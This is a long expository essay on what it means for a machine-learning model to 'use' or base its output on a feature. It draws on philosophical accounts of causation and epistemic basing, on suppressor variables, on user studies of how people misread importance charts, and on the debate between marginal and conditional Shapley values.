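*Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) describes an example with the same structure, which the philosopher Germund Hesslow published in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. But they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. For young non-smokers who would otherwise be likely to become pregnant, the pills lower the overall risk. Many people feel it is right to say both that the pills cause thrombosis and that they prevent it.

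Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects* that the effects along the two paths might cancel exactly, so that taking the pills would be uncorrelated with getting thrombosis. The paper defines the effect along a path as the change that would occur if the cause acted through that path alone. In the running example, moving X2 from 1 to −1 lowers the output by 2 along the path through x2 and raises it by 2 along the path through X1. Weinberger criticises earlier philosophers for explaining such cases by differences between groups of people, as if the pills harmed some women and protected others. The running example supports this criticism, because the two effects cancel in every case.

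The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes James Woodward's account of causation, which distinguishes overall effects from effects along individual paths. A variable C is a *total cause* of a variable E if some intervention on C changes E. It is a *direct cause* if some intervention on C changes E while separate interventions hold all the other variables fixed at some value. It is a *contributing cause* if it affects E along at least one path, which a researcher can test by holding fixed the variables off that path.

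Suppose that C affects E both directly and through a middle variable M:

M = bC and E = aC + cM, so E = (a + bc)C.

If a = −bc, no intervention on C alone changes E, so C is not a total cause. It is still a direct cause, because E changes by a for each unit of C once M is fixed. In the running example, C is X2, M is X1 and E is the output. Here a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, and the condition holds. (Y also enters X1, but it stays the same throughout.)

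Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram shows the inputs as separate variables, as Janzing and colleagues' diagrams do, the true feature X2 is no longer a direct cause of the output, because it acts only through x2 and x1. It is a contributing cause along both paths but not a total cause. The input x2 is both a direct cause and a total cause, since it has only one path to the output. Both readings of "use" thus correspond to recognised kinds of causation.

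Hitchcock thinks it is a mistake to ask which kind is the real one. In his example of two assassins, a captain shouts "fire", his assistant shoots, and the victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Everyone agrees on what would have happened without the order, the shot or the ducking, but people disagree about whether the order caused the victim to survive. Hitchcock argues that once they agree on those facts, there is nothing left to disagree about, and that nobody needs an answer to explain the survival, assign praise or decide what to do.

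Hitchcock argues that people need to know the effect that is relevant to their purpose. A woman who avoids the pills because they cause thrombosis is making a mistake if they would lower her overall risk. But a manufacturer can't refuse to make a safer pill just because the current one already prevents thrombosis, since it may be possible to remove the harmful path and keep the protective one. Similarly, a patient who wonders whether eating breakfast will change her diagnosis needs to know the overall effect, while an engineer who wonders whether a gap in the records could change it needs to know the effect of the input. Hitchcock's argument works less well for a regulator whose rule refers only to "use", because someone still has to decide which effect the rule is about.

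Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, also argue that several notions of influence exist for good reasons, and they add another. If train A's delay makes train B late, and B's delay makes train C late, one can ask how late C would have been if B had arrived on time, or how much delay B added to what it inherited from A. Their method answers the second question by redrawing only the random part of each variable and leaving its dependence on its causes intact. It then measures how much of the uncertainty about the result each random part accounts for, averaged over the orders in which someone could learn those parts.

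In the running example, X2 scores 0 bits because the output always equals Y. In the exclusive-or of two coins, each coin scores half a bit, because learning it first removes no uncertainty and learning it second removes one bit. The measure therefore assigns zero to a suppressor but not to the coins. But X1 also scores 0 if the diagram includes Y, since X1 follows entirely from Y and X2 and has no random part. Neither input then contributes anything, so the measure shows where the variation in the output comes from, not what the model uses.

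### Backups and joint causes

Changing a cause to see whether the effect changes can fail when the cause has a backup. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gunman shoots and kills a victim, but a second would have done so if the first had not, so the victim would have died even without the first shot. Philosophers call this *preemption*. One remedy is to hold fixed the fact that the second gunman didn't shoot, and ask what would have happened without the first shot. The victim would have survived, so the first shot counts as a cause.

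Suppose a hospital gives drug B to every patient who does not get drug A, and a model returns 1 for anyone who got either drug. If the hospital withheld A from a patient now taking it, it would give B instead, and the output would stay at 1. If we deleted A from the patient's record and changed nothing else, the output would change to 0. Changing only the input is the philosophers' remedy, because it holds the other features at their actual values. In the running example, it holds x1 at 0, and the output then changes with x2.

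The remedy fails under *overdetermination*, as when both gunmen shoot and either bullet would have been enough. The same thing happens with "x1 or x2" when both coins are 1, because changing either input alone leaves the output at 1. Changing one coin in the world also leaves the output at 1, since neither coin affects the other. So neither kind of intervention shows that the coins matter to this output.

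Woodward's definition of a direct cause avoids the problem by letting the other variables be held at any value. With x2 held at 0, the output depends on x1. Each coin is also a total cause over the population, because setting x1 to 1 guarantees an output of 1, while setting it to 0 leaves a chance of one half. These claims are about the variables in general, and allowing any fixed value gives poor results for a single case. The clinic's model returns 1 for patients over 65 but reads the file number if the recorded age is above 200. For a patient of 70 with an odd file number, holding the age at 201 would make the output depend on the file number, which had nothing to do with her invitation. According to the Encyclopedia, accounts that combine several interventions can handle many of the standard counterexamples, but not all.

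Experimenters also combine interventions. If a second group of genes takes over whenever the first is inactive, a geneticist can keep the second group switched off and then vary the first. Researchers who ablate, or disable, parts of a neural network have to allow for the same kind of backup.

### Combinations that never occur

Changing one input while keeping the others fixed can produce an impossible case. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. They object to importance scores computed by shuffling a feature's values among cases, because the model must extrapolate to such combinations, where its outputs are unreliable.

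In the running example, changing x2 creates an impossible combination when x1 is 2 or −2. But when x1 is 0, as it is for half of the population, x2 can be either 1 or −1, so changing it turns one real case into another. The two job applicants who both scored 0 on the test are such a pair. In this half, we can see that the output depends on x2 without creating any impossible combinations.

Excluding impossible combinations changes the size of the effect. For a linear model fitted by least squares, a proof in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) implies that shuffling a feature raises the average squared error by twice the feature's squared weight times its variance, regardless of its correlations with other features. In the running example, the increase is 2 for X2. If the new values of x2 are drawn only from those that occur with the actual x1, the increase is 1, because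 x2 can change only where x1 is 0.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three ways to keep the altered cases realistic. The first predicts a feature from the others, shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, and works on a transformed scale that keeps values within their observed range. The second replaces the feature with artificial values that imitate its relation to the others. The third moves a feature only between the ends of a small interval around its actual value. They say the first method measures the information that a feature does not share with the others. If two instruments always agree and the model uses only one, that instrument's reading can't realistically change while the other stays the same, so its score is 0. Avoiding impossible cases can therefore bring back the problem that conditional dependence has with copies.

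Woodward argues that the moon is a cause of the tides even if no physical process could change its pull on the sea without also affecting the tides in some other way. His reason is that we can use the theory of gravity to work out what would happen if the pull alone were different. We can likewise use a model's formula to calculate its output for a retired child. That output is good evidence about the formula but little evidence about how the model treats real people.

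### When nobody knows the causal diagram

Predicting how a change in the world would affect the output requires knowing how the features affect one another. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on algorithmic recourse, the task of telling people what they could change to get a different decision. In general, recourse requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which is rarely available and which observational data alone cannot provide. Experiments can sometimes provide the missing knowledge. A clinic could serve breakfast to randomly chosen patients and compare the model's outputs, but it could not randomly assign patients' ages.

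*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) removes the difficulty by assuming that features never cause one another and that any correlation between them comes from unknown outside factors. Changing a feature in the world then has the same effect as changing the input. The assumption fails in the running example, where X2 helps determine X1.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which changing a model's input reveals a real cause of the target. A model might predict more drownings when someone raises the figure for ice cream sales, although ice cream does not cause drownings. The paper proves that, under four conditions, an input has a non-zero average effect on the prediction exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the target. The model must match the probabilities in the data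 precisely, no relevant variable may be missing, and no feature may be an effect of the target. The data must also be *faithful* to the causal diagram, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the diagram.

With m features, a user has to know only that the target causes none of them, which is m facts instead of roughly m²/2 for a complete diagram. But the running example violates the third condition because X1 is partly an effect of Y, and diagnosis from symptoms violates it too. *FADO* (2026) instead trains a neural network on simulated datasets to estimate the effects of interventions from a table of data. It describes ordinary importance scores as showing which features a model "uses for predictions", and its own estimates as showing which features to intervene on. Like Cheng and colleagues' theorem, these estimates concern effects on the target, so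 they would not show how changing X2 in the world affects the model's output.

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) studies effects on the output. It adopts Woodward's view that a feature helps explain an output if some intervention on the feature would change it. In a chest X-ray, the relevant features are findings such as fluid in the lung, while the model's inputs are pixels. Changing one pixel may have no effect even when changing the background or lighting of the whole picture would. An explanation in terms of inputs alone can therefore miss what matters to a doctor.

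Sani and colleagues reply to the objection about missing knowledge by learning part of the causal diagram from data, with the model's output included as a variable. Their method starts with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection when a statistical test finds independence. It allows for unmeasured common causes and can leave an arrow's direction open when the data do not settle it. But methods of this kind typically assume faithfulness, which cancelling paths violate. Such cancellation might be rare in nature, but least squares produces it whenever the model uses a feature that is uncorrelated with the target, because the fitted output is then uncorrelated with that feature too. In the running example, the method would find X2 independent of the output and remove the connection between them. This would be correct about X2's total effect but would miss its direct path to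 the output.

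## Basing a decision on something: philosophical accounts and everyday judgement

Interventions show what an output depends on, but philosophers who study human belief have long held that a belief can depend on something without being based on it. They also distinguish the reasons a person has from the reasons she acts on. A juror may know that the defendant has a solid alibi but believe in his innocence only because he has a kind face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses the term *basing relation* for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it.

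A belief or decision can be based on a bad reason. In an example from *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby thinks he will meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie, while a brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into Jessie's head. The fortune cookie is Bobby's reason for his belief. The lesion explains why Jessie has her beliefs, but it isn't her reason for holding them. Similarly, the model that predicts rain from lottery numbers bases its forecast on those numbers, even though they are bad evidence.

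### Causes, counterfactuals and beliefs about support

The most common account is causal. A belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief in the right way, either by producing it or by sustaining it. Thephrase "in the right way" rules out cases like one from Alvin Plantinga. You see Sylvia, and your belief that you see her rattles you, so you spill hot tea on your leg and come to believe that your leg hurts. Your belief about Sylvia helped cause your belief about your leg, but it is not your evidence for it. Philosophers call such a route a *deviant causal chain*.

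Deviant causal chains occur in software too. Suppose a clinic stores each patient's record as a line of comma-separated values, and a comma in one patient's surname shifts everything after it by one column, so the model receives her weight as her age. Her surname has changed the output, but hardly anyone would say that the model based its prediction on it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which rules out Sylvia's case but also much ordinary reasoning. If Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, her belief in t is not based on p. McCain accepts this and says that the belief merely depends on p. John Turri instead requires that the way the belief is caused show one of the person's habits of thought, such as taking experience at face value. A similar rule for models would count only effects that pass through the function that training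 produced, which would exclude the misplaced comma. For people, *Epistemic Reasons II* argues that Turri's condition is too weak, because someone can have a bad habit of mind, know that it is bad, and see no connection between a belief and the thought that triggers it.

McCain adds the condition that the reasons must be enough to produce the belief when every other direct cause counts for nothing. In the running example, we can treat a positive output as the belief that Y is +1, and make a feature count for nothing by dropping its term from x1 + x2. When x1 is 0 and x2 is +1, x2 alone still gives a positive output but x1 alone gives 0, so the suppressor x2 passes the test and the informative feature x1 fails. When x1 is +2 and x2 is −1, x1 passes and x2 fails. On this account, the basis therefore changes from case to case, and in half the population it is the suppressor, which carries no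 information about Y on its own.

The counterfactual account grew out of a case in which someone has a good argument for a belief he would have held without it. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot-like cards, which he reads as showing that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could never have convinced him, and he keeps his belief only because of the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer nonetheless knows, through the argument, that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. If so, a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it.

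Marshall Swain tried to keep the link between basing and causation by also counting, as part of a belief's basis, reasons that would have caused the belief if its actual cause had been missing and the belief had remained. Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period. If she had held both beliefs without measuring, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, even though she calculated the period from the length. Others reject the lawyer case itself. Alvin Goldman thought it wrong to say that the lawyer knows anything if the cards alone fix his belief, and *Epistemic Reasons II* agrees that the case is no longer convincing if the argument makes no difference at all.

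The dispute resembles the case of the two identical instruments. If the instrument the model uses had been missing, a newly trained model would have used the other. On a generous counterfactual account, the present output might therefore be based on both. But Swain allows only the smallest changes needed to remove the actual cause, and training a new model is not a small change. Most people would side with Goldman here and say that the model does not base its output on an instrument it does not use.

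A simpler relative of this account appeals to a person's dispositions. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes it roughly as the view that a belief is based on a reason if the person would revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. Overdetermination is a difficulty here too. Someone with two sufficient reasons could lose either one and keep the belief, yet it seems right to say that she believes for both reasons.

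On the remaining account, a person bases a belief on a reason if they believe that the reason supports it. In the standard objection, a cult member named Ezekiel accepts whatever his leader says. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel now believes this too, but that does not make his belief in God the basis for his belief that it is raining. The account also fits small children poorly, since they seem to believe things for reasons without having any concept of evidence. Some philosophers therefore require only that a person *treat* something as a reason, which is possible without that concept. Only this weaker condition could plausibly cover a model. The diabetes model treats a high carbohydrate figure as lowering the chance of disease, regardless of whether it believes anything.

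Philosophers also disagree about what a reason is. Some hold that John's reason for believing that it rained is the fact that the streets are wet. Others hold that it is his belief about the streets, partly because he could reason the same way even if he were wrong about them. The same choice came up between true features and inputs. If a patient ate breakfast but the nurse recorded a zero, the model works from that zero, so at least in cases of error its basis has to be the input, not the meal.

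On the causal account, then, the output in the running example is based at least partly on x2, because the value acts directly, through the route that training built, and the causal chain is not deviant. Denying that the model bases its decision on X2 requires a different argument, and the most promising one concerns the role that a consideration plays.

### Reasons and what changes their weight

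The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a consideration can matter to a conclusion without being a reason for it. In his interview with Marshall, *ethics without principles*, he gives the example of a gun in the butler's cupboard. The gun is a reason to think the butler guilty. If it had looked planted, it would have been a reason to think him innocent. Yet the fact that nobody seems to have meant it to be found is not a further reason to think him guilty. Dancy compares reasons to actors, and considerations of this other kind to backstage staff, who make the performance possible but do not perform.

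Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, sets out Dancy's four roles with examples about duty:

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Favourer: a reason for the conclusion | She is in trouble and needs help, so I ought to help her. |
| Intensifier: strengthens a reason | I am the only other person around. |
| Attenuator: weakens a reason | It is all her own fault. |
| Enabler: something without which the reason would not count | I promised to do it, and I am able to do it. |

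Vorobej thinks two roles are enough. A premise P *supplements* a premise Q if P alone is irrelevant to the conclusion, Q alone is relevant, and the two together support the conclusion more strongly than Q alone does. P is an attenuator of Q if the first two conditions hold but the two together support the conclusion more weakly than Q alone does. On this view, enablers are either favourers or supplements.

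The definition of a supplement is close to that of a suppressor, although neither Dancy nor Vorobej writes about prediction models. In the running example, X2 is useless alone but makes X1 more useful. A suppressor therefore looks more like an intensifier or an enabler than a favourer.

The roles are clearer in Haufe and colleagues' other example, where the noise does not cancel completely. Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, X1 is Y plus noise, and X2 is a separate noise measurement. Both noises follow a bell curve with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The best guess at the noise in X1 is then half of x2, and the log-odds that Y is +1 are (8/3)·(x1 − x2/2). Suppose x1 is 0.5.

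| Value of x2 | Chance that Y is +1 | Effect on the support from x1 |
|---|---|---|
| not known | 73% | |
| −1 | 94% | strengthens it |
| 0 | 79% | strengthens it |
| 1 | 50% | removes it |
| 2 | 21% | reverses it |

With x2 alone, the chance would be 50% whatever its value. So x2 can intensify, disable or reverse the support that x1 gives. The last row follows the same pattern as the planted gun case.

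Dancy writes that in the absence of an enabler, the reason would be no reason. Vorobej objects that a promise still counts as a reason if nobody mentions whether I can keep it, and stops counting only if I can't. Leaving a premise out is different from making it false. The table shows the same difference, since leaving out x2 keeps the chance at 73%, while setting it to 1 lowers the chance to 50%. A test that deletes a feature and a test that changes it can therefore give different results even for a single case.

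One difficulty with calling a suppressor a mere modifier is that nothing in the formula shows that it is one. In the log-odds above, each extra unit of x2 subtracts 4/3 regardless of x1, just as independent evidence against Y = +1 would.

The running example also fits Vorobej's definition over the population but not in any single case. When x1 is 2 or −2, it settles the answer alone, so x2 strengthens nothing. When x1 is 0, neither value favours an answer without the other, though together they settle it, so there is no reason for x2 to strengthen. Vorobej mentions a critic, Brad Hooker, who argues that some of Dancy's examples contain a single complex reason rather than a reason plus a modifier. That description suits x1 = 0 better, because the decision is based on the pair and neither value has a role of its own.

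In the hiring model that corrects a biased test, group membership decides the outcome for the two applicants who both scored 0, because the score alone gives no reason to hire either of them. This weakens the defence that membership only adjusts the weight of the score. The defence is stronger for a model like the one in the table, where the score usually favours one decision before any correction.

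Dancy's distinction helps make sense of how Haufe and colleagues use the word "use". They doubt that a model which only removes variation related to a protected attribute "uses" it for prediction. But when discussing how explanations mislead people, they describe a model "using an uninformative suppressor feature" to clean up an informative one. They also write that most attribution methods try to find the features a model actually uses, but fail to show what role a feature has or how and why the model uses it. Taken at face value, these remarks conflict, because Haufe and colleagues doubt in one place that removing variation counts as use and treat it as use in another.

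The conflict disappears if "uses for prediction" means "uses as evidence about the target", which Dancy would call a favourer, while "actually used" covers every role. The everyday phrase for the wider idea is "taking something into account". A detective can take into account whether the gun looks planted, even if she would cite only the gun as her reason for suspecting the butler. Haufe and colleagues don't draw this distinction, but it would let them say that the model takes X2 into account without treating it as evidence about Y. Supporting that claim requires facts about the population as well as the formula. Taking an attribute into account could still be harmful, and legal phrases such as "on the basis of" could still cover more than evidence.

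### Models without beliefs

These accounts were originally about people. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that talk of beliefs can be extended to models through what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, one could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the currents in its circuits or from its program code, but it is far easier to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and to look for the best legal moves.

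Zerilli argues that something in a model can play the part that a belief plays when we interpret a person, although models do not literally have beliefs. In a tool that scores prisoners for parole, the facts entered about a prisoner act as beliefs. So do the patterns the tool has learned, for example that more than a certain number of past episodes means high risk. Its only counterpart to a desire is the aim of assigning a score.

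According to Zerilli, an explanation in these terms is good enough to judge a decision by if it is brief and lets people predict the outputs reliably. The clearest example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the pictures. We can say that the network believed snow indicated a wolf, and so concluded that an animal pictured in snow was a wolf. Being in snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so we can reject this reason without knowing anything more about the network.

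Knowing what a decision was based on does not always show whether that basis was a good one. Zerilli cites a system that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system "believed" asthma to be a good sign could not have worked out that reason.

A more serious problem is that different sets of beliefs can predict the same outputs. Zerilli considers a model of reoffending that receives criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race, but not race itself. He grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. That is reasonable for someone who wants to predict scores, but it means that predictive success cannot show what a model bases its output on. Suppose a model uses only the first of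 two instruments that always agree. Theเอxplanation "it trusts the second instrument" would be false, yet it would predict every output in the population. Someone could discover the error only by giving the model readings that disagree or by looking at its formula.

Zerilli also accepts that explanations that don't mention beliefs work just as well if they are equally short and predictive. In the running example, "it adds the two numbers" is exactly right, and it is shorter than any account of what the model believes. Explaining a model by its beliefs is more useful when the network is too large for anyone to follow.

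Buijsman, by contrast, argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a trained model is a mathematical function, and that software in general is an abstract specification that many machines can run. On this view, there are strictly speaking no causes inside a model, let alone beliefs. Causal processes do occur on the chip, but they are not what people want to understand when they ask why a model gave an output.

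The remaining kind of dependence is mathematical, meaning that if the input had been different, the output would have been different. Such statements look strange in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman draws on philosophers who make sense of them by comparing impossible situations, but for a model it is easier to run it on another input. The run is a causal process, and it shows how the function's output depends on its input as long as the program has no bugs and the hardware works.

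That proviso resolves the case of the misplaced comma. The surname affects one faulty program but is not part of the function, so the output does not depend on it in Buijsman's sense. The test is the same under Buijsman's account and the causal accounts, changing an input and watching the output, and it gives the same result for x2 in the running example. Whether we call the dependence causal makes little difference to whether a model uses a feature.

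The function alone still cannot show whether a feature is evidence or a correction, but Buijsman also allows for the function's dependence on its training data. For example, face recognition systems were less accurate for people with darker skin, and developers reduced the gap by adding more such faces to the data. Buijsman does not discuss suppressors, but asking how a weight depends on the training data also distinguishes them from ordinary evidence. If X2 had not contaminated X1 in the training data, X1 would have equalled Y and the best weights would have been 1 on x1 and 0 on x2, so the model has a weight on x2 only because of that contamination. In the diabetes example, the weight on carbohydrate would vanish if food did not raise blood glucose. The weight on an informative symptom that shares no noise with the other features would vanish only if the symptom lost its own connection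 with the disease. This is an answer to the "why" that Haufe and colleagues find missing, but it requires knowing how the data arose.

### How people read importance scores

People who receive an explanation rarely have these distinctions in mind. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues cite social science research which finds that everyday explanations are contrastive and that people select causes in biased ways. The apparent basis of the same decision can change with the contrast. We would name the group if asked why the hiring model chose an applicant over someone from the other group with the same score, but we would name the score if asked why it chose her over someone from her own group with a lower score.

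Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists interpret two common tools for explaining models. One fits a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other, SHAP, divides a single output among the features by a method based on Shapley values. The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

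The 11 participants found an average of 2.5 of the six issues, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One who missed it said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence, and that this made sense, although the reason was unclear. Three participants noticed that two columns contained the same information about education, which can split the importance between them and make each look minor.

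In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and about as willing to deploy the model. Across all conditions, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, leaving about two thirds in favour. Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One, looking at a genuine chart, thought the model was right to expect widowed people to earn more because they are more likely to inherit.

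That participant read a score as a reason and supplied the link to the target. Haufe and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with suppressors: if a method keeps highlighting one, people may conclude that it carries indispensable information about the target. The survey did not test suppressors, but if data scientists can come up with an explanation for shuffled labels, they can probably come up with one for age in a disease that has nothing to do with age.

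Non-specialists have trouble even reading charts of feature importance. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree in two experiments on predicted house prices in Boston. Each person saw two charts and answered nine questions about each. Two questions asked which features were most important, four asked whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted price, and three asked about the combined effect of several features. In the first experiment, with 267 people, a typical reader of a simple bar chart got an estimated 87% of the importance questions right, but only 44% of the direction questions and 49% of the combined-effect questions, based on a fitted statistical model.

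People did no better overall with a *waterfall plot*, which lines up the bars to show how they add up to the prediction, than with the bar chart. They did worse at first with a *force plot*, which shows the features pushing the prediction up or down. Redesigning both plots in the second experiment hardly helped. In the combined data, people who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but did slightly worse on the questions. The questions tested whether people could read a chart. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still not know whether a highlighted feature was evidence about house prices or a correction to another feature.

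Researchers misread scores as well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three kinds of claim found in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. No standard method supports any of these claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose. The first concerns the basis of one output, the second the effect of changing an input, and the third the phenomenon itself, yet researchers drew all three from the same kind of score.

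## What importance scores can and cannot show

Many of the scores that people misread are based on an idea from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for a team to divide its earnings when what each member adds depends on who else is already there. Each member receives the average amount by which earnings rise when they join, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. This average is the member's *Shapley value*.

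To score features this way, we treat the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. Two features can join in two orders, so the score of the first feature is

φ1 = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

and the score of the second has the same form. Here v(∅) is the average output over the population, and v({1, 2}) is the actual output. The scores always add up to the difference between the two, a property that writers call *completeness*.

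*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematical case for the Shapley formula, which is the only way of dividing the whole total that meets three conditions: members who always add the same amount as each other get the same value, a member who never adds anything gets zero, and a member's value in two games combined is the sum of their values in each. But these conditions concern v, the function that gives the total for each group of members, and Shapley's theory leaves open what v should be for a model. The function x1 + x2 has no value for x1 alone, so anyone who asks what the model would return "knowing only x1" has to fill in x2 somehow.

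### Two ways to leave a feature out

The *marginal* Shapley value fills in the missing features with values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)].

The *conditional* Shapley value uses only cases in which the known features have their actual values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS].

In the running example, the input (0, 1) gives an output of 1, and the average output is 0. If we know only that x1 is 0, x2 is equally likely to be 1 or −1 under either version, so the expected output is 0. The versions differ when we know only that x2 is 1. The marginal version uses all the values of x1 in the population (−2, 0, 0 and 2), which give outputs of −1, 1, 1 and 3, with an average of 1. The conditional version uses only the values of x1 that occur together with x2 = 1, which are 0 and −2. These give outputs of 1 and −1, with an average of 0.

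Putting these numbers into the formula gives marginal scores of

φ1 = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0 and φ2 = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 1,

and conditional scores of

φ1 = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½ and φ2 = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½.

At (2, −1) the output is also 1. In the marginal version, knowing x1 gives an expected output of 2 and knowing x2 gives −1, so the scores are 2 and −1. In the conditional version, the output must be 1 if x1 is 2, while knowing x2 gives no information about the output, so the scores are 1 and 0.

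| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | −2 and 1 | −1 and 0 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 0 and −1 | −½ and −½ |

Both versions give some credit to the suppressor, X2. Ignoring signs, the marginal scores average 1 for each feature, while the conditional scores average ¾ for X1 and ¼ for X2. The conditional score for X2 is zero in the half of the population where X1 alone determines Y.

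For a linear model, the marginal score of feature j is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, βj(xj − μj). X1 therefore gets 0 at (0, 1) because its value there is exactly average, even though changing x1 would change the output. Janzing and colleagues defend this result, arguing that a value equal to its average does not help explain why an output differs from the average. That is reasonable, but a score of zero for one case is then no evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

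Shapley values handle one case that testing one feature at a time misses. In "x1 or x2" with both coins at 1, the average output is ¾. Learning either coin first raises the expected output to 1 and learning the other then adds nothing, so each coin scores ⅛, the average of ¼ and 0.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The marginal and conditional scores disagree most sharply when the model ignores an input that copies one it uses. In one example, two instruments always show the same result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the model returns the first reading. When both show 1, the marginal scores are ½ for the first instrument and 0 for the second. The conditional scores are ¼ each, because someone who knew only the second reading could predict the output perfectly. Janzing and colleagues use this example to argue against conditional scores. Even though the model ignores the second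 reading, the conditional scores obey Shapley's rule that a member who adds nothing gets nothing. The rule applies to v, and in the conditional version the second reading adds to v by giving information about the first.

The dispute began with SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley scores. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined the scores by the conditional version but used the marginal one as an approximation, because the conditional one is hard to compute. Other researchers, including Aas et al. and Frye et al., then developed better estimates of the conditional version. Janzing et al. replied that the marginal version is the correct one, because it describes what happens when someone sets the model's inputs.

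Kumar and colleagues call this the debate about *indirect influence*. They cite Adler and colleagues, who hold that a feature's information can influence a model through other features. For example, a lender that refuses loans to whole neighbourhoods may discriminate by race without recording anyone's race, and a conditional score can reveal the connection between race and the lender's decisions. Merrick and Taly take the other side, and find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it doesn't affect the model's output.

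Some importance scores can give credit to a feature the model never received. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health records from 25,535 people to fit a linear model of death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, and including it in the explanation lowered the scores of the other features.

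That result illustrates one of Kumar and colleagues' objections to conditional scores, that they depend on which features someone chooses to score. Suppose we add an exact copy of X2 to the running example. The model still computes x1 + x2 and never reads the copy. At (0, 1), the output becomes certain only when X1 and at least one of X2 and its copy are known. X1 completes such a set in two thirds of the possible orders, so its score rises from ½ to ⅔. X2 and its copy get ⅙ each, for a total of ⅓, compared with the ½ that X2 had alone. An auditor could therefore make a suspicious feature look less important by adding a duplicate of it to the list. Conditional scores are also hard to estimate, since d features have 2^d subsets, each with its own distribution to model.

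Marginal scores have a different fault. They depend on the model's outputs for impossible cases. The calculation at (2, −1) includes the output 3 for the input (2, 1), which never occurs. This does little harm for a formula as simple as x1 + x2, but a trained network may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this to build models that discriminate illegally against real people but behave differently on the artificial cases that SHAP creates, so the scores make the models look fair.

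Chen and colleagues argue that the right score depends on the goal, and they recommend marginal scores for being "true to the model" and conditional scores for being "true to the data". To support the first recommendation, they fitted a linear model of loan defaults and let imaginary applicants lower their predicted risk by setting their highest-scoring features to the average. Predicted risk fell much faster when the features were chosen by marginal scores. But the test favours marginal scores, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average.

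Their second experiment is more informative. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to use only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores found more of the 40, because a gene can rank highly even if the model used a near-copy of it instead. Janzing and colleagues object to this property of conditional scores, but it helps when the aim is to find genes rather than to describe the model.

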